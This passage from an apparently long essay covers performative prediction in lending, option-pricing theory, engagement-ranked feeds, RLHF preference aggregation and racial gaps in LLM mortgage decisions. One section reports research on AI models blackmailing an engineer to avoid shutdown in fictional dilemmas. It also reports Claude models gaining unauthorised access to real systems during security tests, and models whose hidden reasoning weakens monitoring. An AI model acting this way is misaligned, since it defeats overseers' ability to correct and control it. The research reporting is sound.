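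HAMP's rules also barred companies from offering the private terms to anyone who qualified for the programme, on the assumption that subsidised terms would work better. About 40 percent of people in HAMP would have received a larger payment cut under a private scheme like those in the study. Ganong and Noel estimate that better-designed terms could have prevented 240,000 defaults at no extra cost to lenders or taxpayers.

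Debt forgiveness made borrowers richer. Those who received it owed an average of $67,000 less than those who got only payment cuts, a saving with a present value of about $34,000 if they repaid on schedule. One could defend forgiveness as help for people whose homes had lost much of their value, even though it did not keep them from defaulting.

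## Can a built-in assumption make itself true?

Acting on some assumptions changes how people behave. This sets them apart from the Treasury's formula, which would have stayed wrong about debt forgiveness however often it was used. People may adapt to a rule, as when customers move money through an account to raise their credit limit. A prediction may change the outcome it is about, as when a borrower judged risky has to pay a higher interest rate and then can't keep up with the payments. Or a theory may spread the behaviour it describes, if people who are taught that everybody is selfish start to look after themselves. Adapting to a rule usually makes a system less accurate, because the old signs of a good borrower become less reliable. The other two effects can make a system look right even if it was wrong at first.

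### Interest rates that cause defaults

Suppose a lender charges an annual interest rate of twice the predicted risk of default. Higher rates make loans harder to repay, so each borrower's actual risk is 5 percent plus a quarter of the interest rate. The lender starts by predicting a risk of 5 percent, which would be correct if it charged no interest. After each round of lending, it retrains its model on the new records.

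| Round | Predicted risk | Interest rate | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 15% | 8.75% |
| 3 | 8.75% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| Eventually | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The final model is accurate, so an auditor who compared its predictions with the lender's records would find nothing wrong. But half of the risk comes from the interest rate, which the lender set based on those predictions.

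In this example a mistaken first guess does not last, since a lender that started with a prediction of 15 percent would also end up at 10. The result changes if the lender offers only two interest rates, for example 10 percent for borrowers with a predicted risk below 9 percent and 20 percent for everyone else. Borrowers who pay the lower rate default 7.5 percent of the time, and those who pay the higher rate default 10 percent of the time, so each group's record seems to justify its rate. Two identical groups could pay different rates indefinitely because the lender once wrongly believed that one was riskier. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described false beliefs that lead to behaviour that makes them true as self-fulfilling prophecies.

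### Stable but not best

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and opens with the example of loan pricing. It calls a model *performatively stable* if the model does at least as well as any other on the data that result from its own use. Retraining a stable model on those data produces the same model, as in the last row of the table.

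A stable model need not be the best one, because each alternative would have produced different data. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce. Suppose the lender measures error by squaring the gap between its prediction and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. If it predicts a risk of *p*, the actual risk is 0.05 + *p*/2, and the average squared error works out as

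0.05 + 0.4*p*.

The stable prediction of 10 percent has an error of 0.09. Predicting zero is wrong, since 5 percent of borrowers would still default, but its error is only 0.05 because it leads to free loans and so to fewer defaults.

No lender would want that model. If a default costs the whole loan, the lender loses 5 on every 100 it lends without interest, but earns 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 at the stable rate. Borrowers would prefer the interest-free loans. So the model with the lowest error is not automatically best for anyone.

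Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain technical conditions retraining converges on a stable model, and that stable and optimal models lie near each other. One condition is that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. In the example, if each point of interest added 0.6 points of risk instead of 0.25, the actual risk would rise from 11 percent to 18 and then 27, and would keep climbing. But retraining can also converge on a bad model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges on the one with the highest error.

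Evidence from real lending supports part of this story. In the mortgage study described earlier, larger payment cuts led to fewer defaults, so the size of a payment does affect whether people default. To complete the loop, a lender would also have to treat the extra defaults caused by higher payments as a fact about its borrowers and raise its prices accordingly. The lender could break the loop by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate it might charge, but it could learn the effect of the rate only if it had charged similar people different rates.

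Higher interest rates can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which higher rates drive away safer customers. Suppose 60 applicants have a 5 percent risk of default and 40 have a 20 percent risk, for an average of 11 percent. If half of the safer applicants leave when the interest rate goes up, the average risk rises to about 13.6 percent, although nobody has become more likely to default. The lender's records would look much the same as if the higher rate had pushed people into default, but lowering it would help by bringing back safer customers rather than by making existing borrowers less likely to default.

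Some predictions turn out wrong because people act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. If a debt adviser calls everyone with a high predicted risk and half of them then manage to repay, the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. A lender that retrained it on those records might conclude that the calls were unnecessary.

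### Applicants who study the rule

The number of books in a home is a good predictor of how well a child does at school. If a school used it to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which the designer publishes a rule, and then each applicant decides whether to change their features to satisfy it. Changing them takes money or effort, so applicants do it only if being accepted is worth more to them than that. The designer tries to choose a rule that will still be accurate after everyone has responded.

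Suppose people with a credit score of 600 or more are good risks, approval is worth 200 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 4 to obtain, for example by moving money around. If the bank sets its cut-off at 600, applicants with scores down to about 550 will raise them to qualify. A bank that expects this can set the cut-off at about 650, so that reaching it is worthwhile only for people who started with 600 or more.

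The bank's decisions are then as accurate as if nobody had reacted, but reliable applicants who started between 600 and 650 have to spend up to 200 on points from which the bank learns nothing. The rule also works badly if points cost some applicants more than others. If each point costs a poorer applicant 10, she will buy at most 20, and the bank will refuse her even if she is reliable and started at 620.

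This approach replaces the assumption that applicants won't react with the assumption that they will react rationally, so the rational-agent model reappears inside a learning system. Applicants have to know the rule and how much money or effort each change takes, and choose whatever leaves them best off. If most applicants have never heard of the cut-off, raising it to 650 turns away reliable people. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network and found that it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how hard gaming was were rough. Spammers probably fit the model better than loan applicants do, because their work depends on getting past filters.

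The model also measures accuracy against the features people started with. That makes sense for unread books. But someone who pays off a credit card to get a loan may have become a better risk. If she had started below 600, the model would still count her approval as a mistake.

Performative prediction includes strategic classification as a special case but assumes less about people. It assumes that the data change smoothly with the model and does not specify anyone's utility, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains. But a lender that doesn't know why its customers change has little basis for predicting what they will do under a very different rule.

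*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses a public credit dataset to test how much such reactions could matter. A standard method was supposed to give ranges that contained the true value 90 percent of the time, but it fell well below that as simulated applicants manipulated their features more. A method that allowed for their reactions stayed close to 90 percent, but only by giving much wider ranges. In both this study and the simulated loan market, the researchers chose how strongly applicants would react, so neither result shows how much real borrowers change. The builders in Nairobi who capped the effect of account activity evidently expected some gaming, but their expectations don't show how much occurs either.

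### Fairness rules and later scores

A lending decision also affects the borrower's next application, since repaying a loan usually raises a credit score and defaulting lowers it. Suppose repaying adds 20 points and defaulting subtracts 80. A borrower with a 15 percent risk of default then gains 5 points on average (0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80), while one with a 30 percent risk loses 10.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to rules meant to help disadvantaged groups, using simulations based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. One rule, *demographic parity*, required a bank to approve the same share of Black and white applicants. Black applicants had lower scores on average, so the bank had to approve many who were likely to default, and the average score of the Black group fell. The next lender would then have had more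 reason to consider the group risky.

This is an argument against equal approval rates in those conditions, but not against every relaxation of the cut-off. In the example with 20 and 80 points, a bank that refuses everyone above a 10 percent risk denies people with a 15 percent risk a chance to improve their scores. Lending to them would narrow the gap between groups, which would widen only if the bank lent to people above a 20 percent risk. That threshold depends on how much a default lowers a score, which Liu and colleagues had to assume. A score is also an incomplete measure of how someone is doing. A borrower who defaults after two years may have kept a job in the meantime because she used the loan to buy a car.

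### Option prices

A theory can affect behaviour even if it makes no predictions about particular people. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005), in *Economics Language and Assumptions*, argue that social theories can create the behaviour they predict by shaping institutions, management practices and what people expect of each other. For example, a manager who believes staff are lazy may install cameras, and staff who resent the cameras may stop working when off camera. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton also argue that people can come to accept a theory whether or not the evidence supports it, once they take its language and assumptions for granted.

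One of their main examples is a formula for pricing options. A *call option* gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, up to a certain date. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth either 120 or 90 next month, and that traders can borrow without interest. An option to buy the share at 100 will then be worth either 20 or nothing. A trader could get the same result by borrowing 60, adding 6.67 of her own money, and buying two-thirds of a share. If the share rises, her holding is worth 80 and she has 20 left after repaying the loan, and if it falls, the holding is worth 60 and she has nothing left. The option should therefore cost 6.67 too. If it sells for 10, she can sell one, use 6.67 of that and a loan of 60 to buy the two-thirds of a share, and keep 3.33 without any risk, which traders call *arbitrage*.

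The formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 extends this reasoning to prices that change continuously. It assumes that trading costs nothing, that people can borrow any amount at the safest rate of interest, and that *short selling* (selling borrowed shares) carries no penalty. MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) calls these assumptions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. The first organised options exchange opened in Chicago that year, and its prices were initially further from the formula's than prices in the older New York market had been.

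By the late 1970s the differences between market prices and the formula's prices had become too small to matter economically. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders, who used them to find overpriced and underpriced options. Their trading moved prices towards the formula. The formula's assumptions also became more realistic. According to the exchange's lawyer, the formula helped persuade people that options were not gambling. Regulators also let some dealers buy shares entirely with borrowed money, provided they held roughly the number of shares given by the formula. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, conclude that the formula succeeded because traders used it and markets changed to fit its assumptions, not because it matched an existing pattern in prices.

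The formula's fit got worse after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. The formula assumes that large price movements are extremely rare, which gave that day's fall in share-index futures a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 160. Options that protect against a crash have since cost more, relative to other options, than the formula implies. The formula may also have contributed to the crash. Some investors used it for a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell more as prices fell. In a column reposted by Today in the Markets, an Edinburgh sociology professor argues that this strategy was sensible when few people used it but probably made the 1987 falls worse once many did. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie uses the word *counterperformativity* for cases like this, in which using a theory makes it less accurate.

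A sceptic could say that the formula was correct all along and traders slowly learned it. MacKenzie replies that the fit would then not have worsened after 1987. But evidence also suggests that traders priced options sensibly before they had the formula. Mixon's *Option markets and implied volatility* (2009) finds that nineteenth-century prices broadly followed modern patterns, including the extra cost of protection, although modern prices are much closer to the model's overall. Chambers and Saleuddin's *Commodities Option Pricing Efficiency before Black, Scholes and Merton* (2019) examines options on tin and copper that the economist John Maynard Keynes traded between the world wars. On average, his prices were as close to the formula as those in today's markets. This is one man's trading in two metals, but it suggests the formula may have refined what good traders already did rather than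 created the pattern.

The exchange's opening may also have improved prices by attracting more traders, whatever formula they used. As MacKenzie acknowledges, comparing prices before and after 1973 can't separate these explanations.

### Could any theory do this?

Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, argue that theories change the world mainly when they are true, or at least truer than their rivals. They believe the options formula spread because it reflected what options were really worth. They also point out that economists have long assumed people are almost perfectly informed and rational, but people have not become so, because nobody has the mental capacity.

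MacKenzie agrees that an arbitrary formula could not have made itself true for long. If Black and Scholes had mistakenly published prices twice as high, sellers could have made riskless profits at the buyers' expense until people stopped using the formula. But unlike Felin and Foss, he thinks a theory can be good enough to survive and still change what it describes.

The same check applies to the lender that created half of its own risk. A rival that charged 10 percent instead of 20 would see only 7.5 percent of borrowers default, and would still earn 1.75 on every 100 it lent. It could take all of the first lender's customers, but it would have to discover this by trying, because in the existing records everyone paid 20 percent and 10 percent defaulted. False assumptions are therefore likely to last longest where nobody can profit from testing them, or where every lender buys the same score.

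In *MacKenzie's Engine*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) worries instead that the claim may be too easy to satisfy. Markets consist of what people do, so in a sense people "perform" every economic theory they use. MacKenzie addresses this by distinguishing between merely using a theory, using it in a way that makes a difference, and using it in a way that makes the theory more accurate. Only the third would show that an assumption had made itself true.

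### Does studying economics make people selfish?

If theories spread the behaviour they describe, people who study a theory of self-interest might become more selfish. Several studies since 1981 have found that economics students behave more selfishly than others, but this may be because selfish people are more likely to choose economics.

Swiss data on more than 28,000 students support the explanation that less generous students are more likely to choose economics. According to the psychologist Adam Grant, 62 percent of economics students donated at least once to a fund for needy students, compared with 69 percent of other students. Among first-year students who had not yet attended a lecture, the figures were already 71 and 75 percent. *Are political economists selfish and indoctrinated?*, a study of giving to two social funds at the University of Zurich, also attributes the difference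 to who chooses economics. Grant replies that teaching could still add to it. The gap is wider among students in general (seven percentage points) than among newcomers (four), but that could also happen if generous students were more likely to drop economics.

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tried to separate the two explanations by measuring how much students changed instead of how selfish they were. They used experiments to measure the generosity of students in four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content. They found no discernible effect on self-interest, or on how selfish students thought other people were, in any of the courses. Using experiments matters because, as the Conversable Economist blog (2024) points out, economics classes might make students more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing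 what they do.

One course may be too short to change anybody's character, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of a whole degree or a career in finance. It also tests only the most direct way a theory could spread selfishness. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton say in *How and Why Theories Matter*, their 2009 reply to Felin and Foss, that a theory can fulfil itself only if people know about it and are able to act on it, and if its supporters have the power to rearrange institutions accordingly. A microeconomics course teaches students the theory without changing their institutions, so the study is little evidence of what happens when an employer replaces trust with bonuses and cameras. The day-care fine might be an example of a theory fulfilling itself through this kind of change, if it really changed how parents saw the teachers' time.

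Even the members of the Chicago options exchange did not become the purely self-interested traders that economic theory assumes. MacKenzie notes that setting up the exchange took a great deal of unpaid work, which such traders would have left to others.

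## What do systems trained on human choices assume about people, and what values do they absorb?

A car lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a social media company has no comparable record of whether its feed did users any good. Its engineers therefore usually train the feed on what users do with each post. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, sharing it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

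A feed that maximises clicks relies on revealed preference, treating each click as a wish to see more of the same. Engineers like this assumption because users click constantly but rarely fill in surveys. But someone may click through every reply in an argument that is making them miserable, and the feed will then show them more arguments.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the assumption on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others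 like it. The comparison was needed because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
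|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by engagement. But when asked, users barely favoured this ranking overall, and they disfavoured it for political content.

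Milli and colleagues made a third feed by ranking the same twenty or so tweets according to users' survey answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Someone who thinks a feed should expose people to other views would not see this as a clear improvement. Survey answers can also mislead, since a person may ask for serious news because she likes to think of herself as the kind of person who reads it.

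The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the experiment recorded their reactions only to individual tweets. Researchers who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. So the experiment is good evidence that what people click on differs from what they say they want, but weak evidence that engagement ranking makes them more hostile in the long run.

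### Learning from pairs of answers

Chatbot developers rely on a more deliberate kind of choice. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of documents. The developer then shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

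To get from choices to scores, they need a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry* formula. If *d* is A's score minus B's, a rater picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Economists use the same formula to study how people choose between products. They derive it by assuming that a person assigns each option a utility, adds a random error and picks the option with the highest total. Under this assumption, the rater is a rational agent who makes mistakes, but makes fewer when the options differ more in utility.

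The formula works well for one person who makes the same choice many times. If she picks A 73 percent of the time, she probably prefers it slightly. But developers pool the choices of many people, and a 73 percent share could also mean that 73 percent of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

Suppose 60 percent of raters mildly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to each of them, and 40 percent strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 3 to each of them. Each rater gets no value from the other answer and always picks their favourite. To reproduce the 60 percent share, the reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But A's average utility is only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while B's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The developer would therefore train the chatbot to give A, even though its average utility is 0.6 lower.

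The result improves if raters are less reliable, because people who care less about a choice make more mistakes, and the frequency of those mistakes indicates how little they care. If each rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group would pick A only 73 percent of the time and the second about 5 percent. A's total share would fall to about 46 percent, and the reward model would correctly score B higher.

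This helps only up to a point. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a similar example in which the mild majority is 70 percent. Its votes for A alone make up about 51 percent of all choices, so the reward model favours A however much the others dislike it. More generally, they show that, under a simplifying assumption about which pairs raters see, standard training gives the most influence to raters who could easily have chosen either way and almost none to those whose choices are certain.

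### The average rater

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. They ask how much average utility a developer could lose by serving this user instead of the real ones. Suppose raters choose an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 more than 99 percent of the time. If each rater compares only one pair, the choices contain too little information for any training method to do well in every population. For each method, there are populations in which the best achievable average utility is about 2.5 times what the method delivers.

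Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, RLHF can do far worse than this limit, while a rival method based on a voting rule comes close to it. In a setting nearer to ordinary use, Aouad and colleagues simulated raters modelled on real people. The results of standard training differed from the population's average preference on 12 percent of comparisons, and those of their own method differed on 8 percent. Their method follows the majority on each pair, which gives the right answer if people's tastes are spread evenly around the average. Tastes are not spread evenly in the 60/40 example, and the method would still choose A.

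All these calculations assume that a 3 for one rater is three times as much as a 1 for another. As with the pauper and the rich man, nobody can establish that from choices. A developer who pools the ratings still has to weigh people against each other, and counting every comparison equally is one way to do that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether the target should be average utility, the utility of a subgroup, each user's own utility, or a compromise that serves no group too badly. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the pooled model fits an average rater who may not match any individual, and proposes correcting for differences in how raters use the scale.

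Even when raters agree on which answer is better, their choices don't show how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two pairs of answers. One answer in the first pair has an obvious spelling mistake, and one in the second gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. The paper proposes asking people directly how much better an answer is.

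### Preferences and reasons

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute four ideas they find throughout the field: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that a rational AI system should too, that a system serves one person by satisfying their preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

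They dispute the first idea, arguing that random error is a poor model of human mistakes because many mistakes are systematic. Suppose raters tend to mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Random errors would average out over thousands of comparisons, but this bias would not, so the reward would favour sounding confident. Engineers could add known biases to the model of the rater, but they would still miss the unknown ones. They also can't recover both a person's biases and her wishes from her behaviour without further assumptions.

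Tan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be compared on a single scale. Someone asked to choose between a frank answer and a kind one may have no settled view of how to trade frankness against kindness. If she has to pick, the reward model will record a preference that did not exist before the question. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what would explain them and might change them.

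*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people also form preferences by using the system. A company that judges its product only by user satisfaction can't tell whether it has served users' wishes or changed them. In a modest case that Milli and colleagues mention, users tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, so over time the ranking also influences the chronological feed that served as the neutral comparison.

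Tan and colleagues propose instead that designers aim for standards suited to a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. This would help with the confident tone, because a rater could check an answer against a standard of accuracy instead of reporting which answer she liked. Human judgement would still be needed, because somebody has to write the standard and training a model to meet it usually takes examples or ratings.

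### Utilities that nobody specified

A language model learns from so much text and so many ratings that its developer can't list the values it may have picked up, whereas a lender's engineers can look up the target their model was trained on. Some researchers therefore infer a language model's utilities from its choices, as an economist would infer a consumer's.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checked whether one utility function could account for the choices. The fit was better for more capable models, which the paper interprets as a sign that coherent value systems emerge as models improve. The inferred preferences often include some that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

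*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first reproduced the finding that models choose consistently, then tested whether their preferences affect anything else. The researchers gave models realistic tasks and promised them an outcome in return for good work. For every task and model tested, promising an outcome the model had ranked highly led to no better work than promising one it had ranked low, or promising nothing. The models may already have been doing their best, or training may have taught them to disregard such promises. Still, a person who chooses money over a mug will usually work harder for the money, and the result gives little reason to think that a model's rankings motivate it in the same way.

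A model's consistency may also depend on what it is asked. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined models' estimates of what a person would pay for flights, hotels and apartments. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $60 more for a direct flight than for one with a single stop, $40 more for one stop than for two, and $150 more for a direct flight than for two stops. The first two figures add up to $100, not $150, so no single utility function can produce all three. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies in all six models they tested. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results don't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, but the inconsistencies matter to anyone who wants a software agent to book flights using such estimates.

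*Alignment Revisited*, a 2025 paper on stated and revealed preferences, compared the principles that models said they followed with the ones that seemed to govern their choices in detailed scenarios. The study had to leave Claude, Anthropic's model, out of part of the analysis because it stayed neutral when asked for a general principle. All the prompts were written by hand and there were few of them, so the results may not extend to differently worded questions. Any utility estimated from a questionnaire may also depend on how the questions were worded.

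### Language models as mortgage underwriters

A more practical test is to give models a job and change one detail. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments that stated applicants' race. Bowen and colleagues turned 1,000 real mortgage records into 6,000 experimental applications for GPT-4 Turbo and found racial disparities in its decisions. Cook and Kazinnik found that models treated otherwise identical applicants differently by race, and that the differences were larger than in lenders' past decisions.

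A real application to an automated system would rarely state race so openly, so Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders in five American states had refused, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They showed each application to four small, freely available language models twice, once unchanged and once with the area's relative income and percentage of minority residents replaced by those of a mostly white area. They matched the areas to keep the incomes, measured relative to the city, close.

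The table counts results for 15 comparisons, one for each state and minority group. The third column gives an example of a comparison with a large gap for that model.

| Model | Minority area refused significantly more often | Refusal rates in one comparison | Significantly more reasons given for minority area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 54.7% v. 34.0% (Hispanic, New York) | 14 of 15 |
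| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 50.4% v. 37.3% (Hispanic, New York) | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 68.7% v. 62.5% (Black, New York) | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 49.8% v. 47.5% (Black, Illinois) | 12 of 15 |

When Mistral refused both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the one in the minority area. An auditor who looked only at approvals would probably have missed this and passed the model. American lenders have to report standard reasons for refusals, and applicants can use these to see what to fix before they try again, so a longer list could discourage someone from reapplying.

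The researchers also added instructions to the prompt. One told the models to base the decision only on the applicant's finances and not to let the neighbourhood influence it. Such instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. Across the models, they also increased the disparity in refusals that gave "other" as the reason, which an applicant can hardly contest.

These models had about eight billion weights or fewer, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and lenders may not show a model an area's racial make-up. Since lenders had refused every applicant, there are no repayment records to show which of the models' decisions were mistaken. But the models differ from a scorecard in that nobody gave the neighbourhood a weight, chose default as the target or worked out a cut-off from gains and losses. Llama-3.1-8B would have approved about two-thirds of the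 refused New York applications in the table when they came with a white area's figures. A lender using such a model could not say what rule the model was applying, or tell from these results whether the models picked up the pattern from documents, ratings or both.

### Written values and observed behaviour

Some developers now publish the values they intend their models to have. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Readers can disagree with published values more easily than with unstated ones, such as a lender's zero weight for borrowers. The documents are evidence of what developers intend, but they don't establish whether the models act on those values.

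In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in Claude in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that Claude's training had mostly covered conversations, whereas in the dilemmas it was acting by itself with tools such as email. With little training for such situations, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. It misbehaved more when the character it was playing had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

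So a value that nobody at the company intended may have come from science fiction. The team tried several ways of replacing it, mostly on the older Claude Sonnet 4.

Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Choosing the training examples by the score of a reward model trained on human preferences was even less effective, probably because its scores were also unreliable in such situations. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

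The team got the same improvement from a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice based on the constitution. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results fit Tan and colleagues' view that a system needs to learn reasons as well as choices.

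Kutasov and colleagues also report where training did not carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so they had not fully taken on the character described in the constitution. The researchers do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

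Some of that behaviour has since occurred outside fiction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that good results on fictional dilemmas were not enough to rule out such behaviour. They do not show how often ordinary users would encounter it, because the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

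Lindsey (2026) works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten faults already had public tests, so Lindsey's warning still holds for situations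 nobody has thought to test.

Finding those situations may also become harder. Investigators have often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal calculations directly, which could help distinguish a model that shares its developer's values from one that only behaves well in tests.

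## Is there a workable alternative to the self-interested individual?

Some critics trace much of the harm done by automated decisions to treating people as separate individuals, as when a lender's spreadsheet has one row per loan or a chatbot's reward model pools the ratings of people who never meet. The alternative they mention most often is *ubuntu*, a moral philosophy found across sub-Saharan Africa, which holds that "a person is a person through other persons".

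### Persons through others

In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the technology researcher Sabelo Mhlambi argues that artificial intelligence inherited a Western view that the ability to reason is what makes someone a person. Europeans who held this view denied that Africans, indigenous peoples and women were fully rational, and used that denial to justify slavery, colonial rule and exclusion from politics. Those exclusions shaped today's economies, and therefore the data machines learn from. Mhlambi adds that because people think of machines as rational, they overlook how uncritically a learning system copies discriminatory patterns.

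Ubuntu bases personhood on relationships rather than reasoning. In Mhlambi's account, which Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary*, people become persons by serving their community, and they can lose and regain that standing. It depends on how their actions affect social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who harms these is still human, but is "not a person" in the moral sense.

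Mhlambi traces several harms to the older view, including discrimination in credit scores, hiring and criminal sentencing. Two others are "surveillance capitalism", in which companies record people's behaviour to predict and manipulate it, and "data colonialism", in which they extract data from poorer countries much as colonisers extracted goods. In an interview for BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, Mhlambi proposes involving communities in building the systems that affect them, changing who gets venture capital, spreading technical skills, and making companies choose people over profit when the two conflict. Mhlambi accepts that seeking fairness and consensus will make development slow, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020).

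Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic injustice* (2021) builds on Mhlambi's paper but focuses more on how designers come to know things. Besides ubuntu, it draws on Black feminist thought, which treats lived experience as the most reliable guide to injustice, and on a branch of cognitive science in which people understand the world by engaging with it and with each other. Birhane argues that designers should start from the people a system harms most, since those people are best placed to recognise the harm. Designers should also stop treating bias as an error they can permanently remove from a dataset, because ideas of fairness keep changing. They should try to understand a pattern before using it to predict, and remember that sorting people changes society. Birhane deliberately offers no list of solutions, and describes ethics as a habit rather than a method.

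Research on lending gives some support to the advice about understanding. Ganong and Noel studied why people default, and their findings help to explain why lower payments reduced defaults more than debt forgiveness did. However, they used bank and mortgage records rather than borrowers' own accounts.

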